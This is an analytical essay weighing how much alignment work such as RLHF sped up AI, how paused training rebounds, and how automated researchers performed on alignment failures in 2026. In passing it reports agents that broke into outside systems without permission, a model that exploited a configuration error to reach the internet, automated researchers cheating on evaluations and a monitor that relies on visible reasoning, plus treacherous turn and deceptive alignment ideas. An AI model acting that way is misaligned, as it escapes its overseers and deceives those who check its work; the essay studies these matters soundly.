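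A second piece of evidence from AI Impacts concerns bursts of progress rather than pauses, so it bears on *r* more directly. Someone from the organisation described it in a comment under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. They compared two simple models of technological progress. In one, progress follows a steady underlying trend, so an unusually large advance today is little guide to where the technology will be in ten years, and *r* is close to 1. In the other, advances of random size arrive at random times and accumulate, so a large advance permanently brings later milestones closer, and *r* is 0.

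In data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. That supports the second picture and counts against Christiano's prediction of slower progress later, which he had called "a really strong bet". The commenter still guessed that Christiano was right, but offered the result as a reason for caution.

It deserves about that much weight, because AI Impacts never published the work, the data set was small and probably incomplete, and nobody did rigorous statistics on it. The researchers also left out the model that the commenter found most realistic, in which a field has a limited supply of possible advances and each one leaves fewer for later. Christiano's dry tinder metaphor assumes the same model. They didn't test it because the trends in their data weren't slowing down, but the effect would be hard to see in a technology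 whose possible advances haven't yet begun to run out.

### The pauses of 2026

Two leading AI companies paused some of their training in 2026. OpenAI did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then halted some reinforcement learning after its own agents acted without permission on the internet (Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

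In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By December OpenAI had a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways.

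Anthropic's longer delay came in the autumn. In October, the company disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing that it had put off pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), it also warned investors in the filing that such pauses could leave it behind its competitors. On 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

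There is little evidence for or against a rebound in what these companies did next. Anthropic's new run was not due to start until January, so nothing has followed it yet. OpenAI released a model within about two months of resuming, but nobody outside the company knows when it would have come out otherwise, and a difference of eleven days is hard to detect in an ordinary release schedule.

The whole field also sped up over the same period. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its researchers credited much of this to help from AI. Anyone who compared progress before and after a delay could easily mistake this general acceleration for catching up.

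Neither company stopped everything. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued at Anthropic, so the January run may use better methods than the November one would have, and the finished model may be less than six weeks late. Moving 100 people to other work makes a longer delay more likely. Anthropic also kept releasing new models, on 22 September and 9 November.

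Outsiders can't confirm how much of the delay was real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, but it accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether the company had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway.

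Even with a better measurement, we would learn little about a pause across the whole field. When one company stops, its competitors keep publishing and releasing models, its suppliers keep making chips, and new researchers keep entering the field. The company can copy what it missed, much as Chinese companies follow American ones, so it may recover quickly even if a field that stopped together would not. It can also fall behind for reasons unrelated to the speed of AI progress. Amodei said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June, but this was a loss of position relative to its competitors. To learn how a whole field recovers, we would need a pause that included the competitors and lasted long enough to change people's investments, the factories they build and the careers they choose.

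## Is time with more capable systems worth more than time now?

Christiano guessed that a day of technical safety work will be worth about twice as much when AI systems are very powerful as it was in 2023. He didn't derive the number, so testing it means looking at his reasons.

### Why later time might be worth more

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano expected people to do the great majority of effective safety work on systems much closer to posing a risk, because those systems can show the failures he worries about. One is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Another is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. Until a model fails in these ways, researchers have to guess what the failures will look like.

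Some safety methods also need capable models before they work. Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI hoped to move beyond RLHF to debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and methods that break a hard task into easier parts. He expected these to start working with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but later said he had been off by about two orders of magnitude. He granted that researchers could have waited for better models and meanwhile worked on approaches that suit smaller ones.

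The value of time also depends on how many people are doing safety work. In a footnote about his years at OpenAI, Christiano wrote that bringing forward the kind of awakening to AI that ChatGPT caused by a week did no major harm, and was plausibly good, because so little work to reduce the risk was happening in any given week of 2018. By 2023 he considered further acceleration harmful, so the balance shifted sometime between those years. The release of GPT-3 in 2020 is a reasonable marker for the shift, though the argument doesn't depend on any particular model.

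Christiano expected the value of time to keep rising in policy as well, because governments react largely to what AI can do. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he judged one extra day for policy in 2023 far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and expected that value to double several more times. Two more doublings would make *k* equal to 4 for policy work. With a clawback of 0.5, ten days of acceleration would then yield a net gain worth ten present days.

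One objection is that altruists do almost all the useful policy research, and would do it whether or not AI looked impressive. Christiano didn't find this plausible, since policy research had grown and become more relevant. A more serious problem is that attention can produce bad policy. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, but warns that badly executed attempts to restrain AI could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. So a day of intense attention is worth four ordinary ones only if people use it reasonably well.

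Christiano's own views on experiments suggest *k* may be lower for some technical work. Many researchers fear a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to overpower its overseers. Replying to critics of his RLHF essay, he argued that researchers can produce this behaviour in weak models by giving them even weaker overseers, and would probably learn enough from a few such cases to handle new ones. If so, some of the most important experiments don't need near-dangerous systems. One critic doubted that the lessons would carry over unless the weak models gained their abilities in the same way as future dangerous ones, and worried that building such models would advance capabilities.

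### Research that has to happen in order

The alignment researcher Nate Soares thinks that counting the total amount of safety work overlooks what is scarce, which is time for research whose steps must be done in order. Extra people can't speed up that research much, though they can do other kinds of research at the same time.

He illustrates this with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can split 900 of them into five-year pieces and do them in parallel. The other 100 are four projects that each take 25 years no matter how many people work on them, so the whole job takes at least 25 years even if all four run at once. Suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is 26 years away. Work that brings AGI two years closer is then fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel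 research.

In the earlier calculation, *k* is 1 for the 25-year projects, because a year of serial work takes a year whenever it is done. The clawback still matters, because if later progress slows enough to return one of the two lost years, there are just enough years left for a 25-year project. But if the net loss is more than one year, no amount of extra talent near the end can make up for it.

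Soares thinks observing how existing models behave is closer to parallel work, since many people could do it at once, while finding the right concepts for understanding minds is closer to serial work. He compares the search for concepts to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required somebody to withdraw for years and rebuild the basic ideas. He adds that a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation, trained in the old framework but young enough to find a better one. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he doubts that an influx of brilliant people could complete them in five years.

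He also expects the final stretch to be short. He thinks several groups will make the same discoveries at about the same time, researchers will publish crucial ideas before they recognise the danger, and poor security will let secrets out. Excited developers will also convince themselves it is fine to continue. He therefore rejects the defence that work is good because it advances alignment more than capabilities. If the alignment progress could be made in parallel, others could have made it later, but the lost serial time cannot be recovered.

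The argument is valid, but Soares assumes its most important number. His examples show that some great theories took years of concentrated thought, but not that making AI safe requires a theory of that kind. One reader suggested that a less rigorous craft of alignment might be good enough for roughly human-level systems, which could then help people align the next ones. Another asked whether building AGI also has serial steps. If it does, work that advances only the parallel part of capabilities research would hardly make AGI arrive sooner.

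It also matters when the serial research can begin. A reader gave an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In small image networks trained on handwritten digits, the patterns that individual parts detect make little sense to people, but in larger networks trained on photographs, most make sense. Researchers couldn't have learned to read those patterns before the larger networks existed.

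Suppose that dangerous systems are ten years away, that some line of research needs models that are four years away, and that somebody speeds up progress so that those models arrive after three years instead. If slower progress afterwards recovers half of the lost year, the dangerous systems arrive after nine and a half years. Research that needs the models would get six and a half years instead of six, but research that could start today would get nine and a half instead of ten. So two people who agree that alignment needs long serial work can still disagree about acceleration, because they disagree about whether that work can start now.

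In reply to Soares, Owen Cotton-Barratt said he cares about the time between understanding the basic shape of what will lead to AGI and reaching strong superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He guessed that each doubling of this period is worth about 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future, and thought that keeping actual systems close to what the technology allows could lengthen it. Because he counts in doublings, an extra day is worth more when the period is short, with a day in a six-month period worth eight times as much as a day in a four-year one.

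Others doubted that capabilities work would lengthen the period at all. One asked why it wouldn't bring the end of the period forward as much as the beginning. Another thought people would probably build superintelligence before they understood how it worked. A third suggested that we already know the basic recipe, which is very large language models with something like RLHF. If that is right, the period has already begun, and capabilities work can lengthen it only by slowing later progress more than it speeds up progress now.

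### What alignment research needed in 2026

Some findings of 2026 clearly depended on capable models. Anthropic investigated incidents in which its agents had acted without permission on the internet, and concluded that its audits before release hadn't revealed misalignment that severe. It couldn't identify a single root cause, but it has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the permitted limits. Nobody could have discovered this problem in a model too weak to break into anything. But Anthropic had access to the models before release and still missed it, so access to capable systems is valuable only when researchers know what to look for.

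AI systems that do alignment research themselves provide a different sort of evidence. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one kind of jailbreak. In April, Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

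The most detailed study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, to work on ten failures:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks, in which a disguised harmful request gets past a model's refusals
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
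- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent the model to a separate evaluator. The researchers shared their results and built on each other's code. Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed, averaged over three to five tests. A method scored zero if any one test failed to improve. A monitor rejected methods that copied the behaviour of a stronger model or used test data.

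The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also improved results for all ten failures on a test the automated researchers had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and his co-authors collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who covered seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours each. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. On all seven failures, the best automated method beat the best human idea, and the search took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human proposals averaged 20%.

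The contest was far from equal, because the humans submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed, whereas the automated team's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how well the automated team did. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources. It may be more informative that giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from made no difference, which suggests that trying things quickly mattered more on these problems than having a good first idea.

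The study also did not establish that the fixes left general ability intact. The check rejected a method only if a model's performance fell by a statistically clear amount, and on instruction-following it would usually have missed a drop of less than about 11 points. The instruction-following score fell for all ten failures, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Those drops may be partly noise, but such a consistent decline looks more like a real loss of ability.

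These results only partly support a high *k*. The failures were in tiny models of two to seven billion parameters, so the research didn't require dangerous systems to study, although it did require a very capable model to do the work. Better AI mainly made the research faster and cheaper. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

A second experiment was closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the search optimized directly for the automated audit that produced these scores, so some of the gain may be specific to that audit.

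The study is also relevant to Soares's argument. An automated team that tries 150 methods in two days, learning from each result, is doing serial research very quickly. It can do so because each experiment takes half an hour and ends with a score. A new conceptual framework may not have a score. Chen and colleagues also warn that some harder failures may appear only during days of independent work, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Extra agents can do more of these runs at once, but each run would still take days.

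For this reason, they fear that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. That would undermine Christiano's expectation that the two speed-ups roughly cancel out. Under his central guesses, acceleration breaks even. If AI also made safety research three times faster and capabilities research five times faster, each later day would be worth six present days instead of two, but the clawback would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 because companies would find the remaining improvements sooner. Ten days of acceleration would then produce a net loss of four present days. With the two speeds swapped, there would be a net gain of nearly seven.

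Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the same issue through the question of whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they already help develop their successors. The August study shows that models can help a great deal with failures that people already know how to measure, but it doesn't compare this with how much they help capabilities research.

### If dangerous systems are already near

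*k* compares the value of later time with the value of time now, so it is probably lower in 2026 than when Christiano made his guess in 2023. Many more people now work on safety, and models can do some of the research. *k* tends towards 1 as dangerous systems get closer.

The clawback shrinks as well, because the days come back gradually. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a day doubles every two years, and that a ten-day speed-up would eventually return five days, spread evenly over two years as other researchers find fewer improvements left to make. If dangerous systems arrive before the two years are over, the days not yet returned are lost.

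| Time until dangerous systems | *k* | *r* | Net cost of ten days of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4 | 0.5 | −10 (a gain) |
| 2 years | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| 6 months | 1.2 | 0.125 | 8.5 |

The table favors acceleration because it treats every returned day as if it came at the end. Even so, an improvement that would have been clearly worthwhile four years before the danger is mostly a loss one year before it. The exception would be if the value of time rose extremely fast, perhaps because automated researchers were getting much better every month. If that value doubled every six months, *k* would still be 4 with a year to go, and the third row would break even. But the same automated researchers would probably speed up capabilities research too, which would reduce *r* again.

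People disagree about how near we are. Agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other organisations' systems without being told to, and current models already help build the next ones. But the automated researchers in the August study were not trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those cases the researchers retrained the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

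People also disagree about how much time will remain once AI reaches roughly human level. Soares expects a handful of years if we are lucky. One of his readers expected AI to take at least a few years to go from matching a not very bright person to matching the mathematician John von Neumann, and even longer to far surpass him. If that reader is right, speeding up AI today would give up time now but could still leave valuable time with more capable systems.

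A developer that is ahead of its competitors can also get time with very capable systems more directly, by slowing down and using the time for safety work. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". It doesn't bring the danger forward, but it provides only as much time as the lead allows, which may be very little if everyone is racing. Carlsmith thinks such restraint will matter even if AI does most or all of the alignment research, because the AI systems doing it will need time too.

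## How much did RLHF speed up AI?

RLHF is the best-documented case of alignment work that also made AI more useful and so may have sped up its development. Its developers explained why they built it, OpenAI measured its effects, and in early 2023 Christiano debated its impact with Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Their estimates of how much sooner powerful AI would arrive range from a few days to sixteen weeks, though not all of the estimates are of the same thing.

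### Why alignment researchers built it

By 2015 Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it to take the actions they judged best. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people often can't tell what an action will lead to, and a treacherous turn might do its damage before anyone could respond.

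Christiano wanted to work on remedies for these problems. One was iterated amplification, in which people judge a model's work with help from AI assistants. Another was adversarial training, in which researchers look for situations where a model misbehaves and train it on those. Both require a model that can learn from a small amount of expensive human judgement. Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought this was impractical and so took little interest in what might go wrong later. He built RLHF partly to change their minds.

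When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered simulating human feedback with an algorithm. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. The first project, on Atari games and simple simulated robots, went surprisingly well. A language-model prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up.

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year, hoping to start with RLHF and later work on debate. In 2018 he started a larger team, which completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over and improved the method until it seemed ready for commercial use. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Ryan Lowe came to lead work on applying RLHF to OpenAI's products.

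Christiano also thought researchers would learn more about RLHF's eventual failures by building it and looking than by arguing about them. He thought much of the earlier alignment research mattered only if RLHF needed an impossible amount of human feedback, so finding out that it didn't would help people choose better problems.

In an October 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called RLHF very simple and said he had pretty much expected somebody to do it at some point, so his work was "mostly a case of acceleration". That leaves open how much earlier RLHF came because of his work, and how much difference this made.

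### What InstructGPT measured

The main evidence about what RLHF achieved comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts. It first trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using supervised learning on about 13,000 prompts. For RLHF, the contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts.

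OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen prompt with examples. Careful prompting could therefore recover some of the gain without further training.

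The study also lets us separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of imitation. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons against a model that had gone through only the supervised training.

Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done. They saw this as good news for safety, because companies may refuse to use an alignment method that makes their models worse. But the method's commercial appeal may also have sped up AI.

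RLHF mostly made the model better at doing what people asked. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it should have used only the information supplied. RLHF made the model worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions, and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when researchers told it to be toxic.

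### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Two months later, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because imitation worked nearly as well. Habryka replied that he was very confused, since RLHF seemed to be roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and the enormously successful ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that to RLHF.

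When Habryka was pressed to defend the figure, he estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that this total varied by about half from year to year, and that half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT would need to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to be worth $10 billion. He found this plausible because ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product of recent years.

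Christiano had initially called the figure unreasonable. He thought that if ChatGPT deserved that much credit, so did GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's investment and many other causes, and the total would far exceed the variation to be explained. Someone in the discussion pointed out that the sizes of independent effects don't add up this way. Their variances add, and each variance is proportional to the square of the effect's size. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion.

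Christiano was probably happy to agree once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, since $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of the total. Another reader thought the total was much too high and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies. But if ChatGPT's share of the variation stays the same, a smaller total shrinks the $10 billion in proportion, and investment still rises by 2% to 5%.

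Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He didn't show a calculation, but a rough check is easy. If a year's progress were proportional to that year's investment, 2% to 5% more money would add one to two and a half weeks of progress. The true figure should be lower, because extra money brings diminishing returns.

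A lasting increase in investment has a larger effect. If, for illustration, investment grows by half every year, raising it by 2% to 5% makes it reach each level two and a half to six weeks sooner. AGI would be sped up by less than that, because more money doesn't speed up everything that progress depends on. So Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks looks reasonable, though perhaps a little low.

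Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks overall, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Habryka thought the investment ChatGPT brought in would accelerate AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go to companies trying to build AGI directly. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks for the investment's effect gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also expected the new investment to attract more, and saw a smaller chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified competition.

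| Whose estimate | What would have been missing | Delay to powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | 2% to 5% of AI investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

The "few days" comes from a footnote that Christiano later added to his essay. His wild guess was that he had been among the 100 people who sped AI up most, but not the top ten, and that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. The estimate covers his work on training language models as well as RLHF, and he thought the involvement of safety-minded people in language models was a better argument for harm than RLHF.

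Habryka estimated that ChatGPT sped up AI by eight to sixteen weeks. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF alone sped up AI by at least four to eight weeks. It isn't clear whether he allowed for slower progress later. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano guessed that faster progress later would cancel half to two-thirds of a one-year slowdown in 2023. If the same holds for acceleration and Habryka hadn't already allowed for it, his estimate for ChatGPT would shrink to between three and eight weeks.

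### Would supervised training have been enough?

Much of the disagreement was about what OpenAI could have done without reinforcement learning. Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. He credited its success to the public's low expectations of language models and to its being a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use. Habryka thought that good training conversations would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave OpenAI finer control, for example over whether the chatbot made controversial remarks.

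OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that people had rated highest. It used RLHF for text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two. One participant, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for about a year, found that the big improvement came with text-davinci-002 and that the gain from text-davinci-003 was much less clear. Another had run several small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and got unimpressive results, but found ChatGPT much better at conversation on the day it came out.

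Comparing text-davinci-003 with text-davinci-002 probably understates what human feedback contributed. Text-davinci-002 had also learned from people's ratings of a model's answers, which some participants counted as a kind of reinforcement learning, and it might not have existed if nobody had worked on RLHF. A better baseline is the supervised model in the InstructGPT study, which imitated only answers that people had written. It lost to the RLHF model by a wide margin. On the other hand, text-davinci-003 may have included improvements unrelated to RLHF.

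In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, known to users as Sydney, to its search engine Bing. It soon became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took the episode as new evidence about RLHF's effect. He argued that, if Gwern was right, the next best method had produced a product that was not economically viable.

One participant replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly, since text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did, even though neither was trained with RLHF. Gwern added that Sydney could search the web, so users could plant text there for it to find. Microsoft later confirmed that the Bing chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, a stronger model than ChatGPT's, which makes the two chatbots even harder to compare.

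Still, the argument about Sydney produced a good point in Habryka's favour. Ordinary tests measure the quality of a model's typical answers, but a company deciding whether to release a chatbot also worries about the worst answers hostile users can get from it. Another participant guessed that RLHF improves good answers only a little and does more to prevent bad ones. If that is right, a modest difference in test scores could mean a large difference in commercial value.

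Some later evidence comes from John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who said in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he led the creation of ChatGPT. According to TwinMind's machine-written summary of that interview, he thought outsiders could have come close to ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 if they had had access to it. One round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, and they would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers. If the summary is accurate, Christiano was right that OpenAI could have managed without reinforcement learning, but the substitute would have taken more work than he suggested and still relied on human feedback.

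### Who else would have built it?

Christiano's other main argument was that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He thought Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman was a specialist in reinforcement learning who turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and would probably have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

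Schulman's role in ChatGPT is now clear, but it is still unclear what he would have done otherwise. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano at other organisations. He did not count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT came out, but Irving was one of its leading researchers, so it is not independent evidence either.

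Other groups were pursuing the same goal with different methods. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two collections of language tasks written as instructions, which other researchers had published in 2021. The contractors preferred InstructGPT 78% to 79% of the time. But I find it hard to believe that the other groups would have stopped making progress once companies saw how much a helpful chatbot was worth. Without RLHF, it seems more likely than not that another method would have filled its role within a year or two, though nobody can test this.

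One reader argued that replaceability undermined the whole defence, because the work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing things sooner is the main effect of most science and engineering, so it matters a lot. This applies to the benefits as well as the harms. If RLHF would have arrived two years later without him, his work gave alignment researchers two more years to study it and companies two more years to sell it.

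Estimates of this kind can also add up to more than the total effect. Another reader gave the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company alone. Each is credited with the company's full effect, so their separate effects add up to twice that. RLHF and GPT-3.5 may be similar, since ChatGPT needed both a strong model and some way of making it helpful.

### Did ChatGPT start a race?

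Habryka worried most that more companies would join the race to AGI. He thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, two companies he considered less careful than the leading AGI companies, and he expected this to make regulation harder. After Reuters reported an estimate that ChatGPT had the fastest-growing user base in history, he raised his estimate of its impact by 50%. Christiano agreed that new entrants might matter more than the weeks of speedup.

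Others in the discussion thought that large companies might welcome regulation that hurt smaller rivals, and that sudden changes in art and writing might make the public more willing to support it. By October 2023 Christiano was glad that policy discussions had started. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had been harmful overall, but said this was not very clear and that the publicity was much less harmful than speeding up AI in general. He thought that if people had started paying attention later, they would have had less time to prepare before AI became dangerous.

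New companies entered the field after ChatGPT. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, for example, and it now trains some of the most capable models. But Anthropic had entered before ChatGPT, and GPT-4 was only months away when ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT very probably drew companies in sooner. It is much harder to tell whether it drew in any that would otherwise have stayed out, and Habryka's higher estimate depends partly on that.

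### Turning a capability gain into days

Most techniques cause far less excitement than ChatGPT did, so their effects are easier to estimate. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best models have been improving by about 15 points a year. If every leading company adopts a technique that adds half a point, AI moves ahead by 0.5/15 of a year, or about 12 days.

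If others would have found the same technique six months later, the 12-day head start lasts six months, and then AI is back where it would have been. Dangerous systems that arrive within those six months come up to 12 days early, while later ones come no sooner than they would have anyway, apart from any knock-on effects.

In general, the expected speed-up in years is

*pg*/*v* + *n*,

where *g* is the gain in points, *v* is the normal rate of progress in points a year, *p* is the probability that nobody else would have found the technique before dangerous systems arrive, and *n* is the knock-on effect. For example, suppose *p* is 20%. The direct effect is then 2.4 days instead of 12. If better products also attract enough investment to raise the pace of progress by 1% for six months, that adds nearly two days, which the field keeps even after others would have found the technique. The total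 is about four days.

Every part of this calculation is uncertain. Half a point is hard to distinguish from noise, and a technique that helps one generation of models may do nothing for the next. Gains also overlap, so two techniques worth half a point each may add less than a point together. If a hundred research teams each claimed half a point in the same year, the total would be 50 points, more than three times the actual progress. A technique that only one company uses may not move the frontier unless that company is in the lead. *p* and *n*, which often matter most, are guesses about what other people would have done.

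The choice of measure can matter even more. RLHF would count as no acceleration on the standard language tests where InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3. But the gain in following instructions that Davidson and colleagues estimated would equal roughly four years of progress if effective computing power grows about eightfold a year. Neither figure is an estimate of when dangerous AI will arrive. RLHF probably affected that date mainly through the money and people that ChatGPT attracted, so nearly all of its effect would be in *n*, which no benchmark measures.

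## Do researchers underestimate what their work adds to capabilities?

Conjecture distrusts estimates like Christiano's guess that his own work brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, the company argues that researchers tend to underestimate how much they speed up AI. It claims that others may not make the same discovery soon, that small early gains compound, and that many small contributions add up. It adds that money and prestige reward people for finding excuses to advance capabilities, and that one group can go ahead even when everyone else thinks it shouldn't. Conjecture concludes that anyone who wants to advance capabilities for the sake of safety needs an overwhelming case rather than a plausible one.

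### Would somebody else have done it soon?

Conjecture argues that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard, and that before ChatGPT, few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning and they faced little commercial pressure. An idea that seems obvious to one researcher might therefore not occur to anyone else for a long time.

An older proposal, *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, says that safety researchers at the time of GPT-2 were close to a consensus on the opposite view, that if they didn't do a piece of work, somebody else probably would within six months. Its author had given up ambitious projects for fear of advancing capabilities, and someone else had always done the same thing soon afterwards. This is only one person's recollection, and a project that could make a researcher's career is likely to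 attract competitors. The author wasn't fully convinced either, because the consensus could have come from motivated reasoning and groupthink among researchers who wanted to keep doing their research and saw nobody around them worrying. The author suggested that up to four people spend as long as two years studying the question properly.

Conjecture's argument has weakened since 2023 because it depended on a lack of competition. Companies now compete fiercely to improve chatbots and coding agents, so they will probably soon find any improvement that would help sell either. The argument still applies to topics that companies ignore, which is awkward for safety researchers, who often choose a topic because others neglect it.

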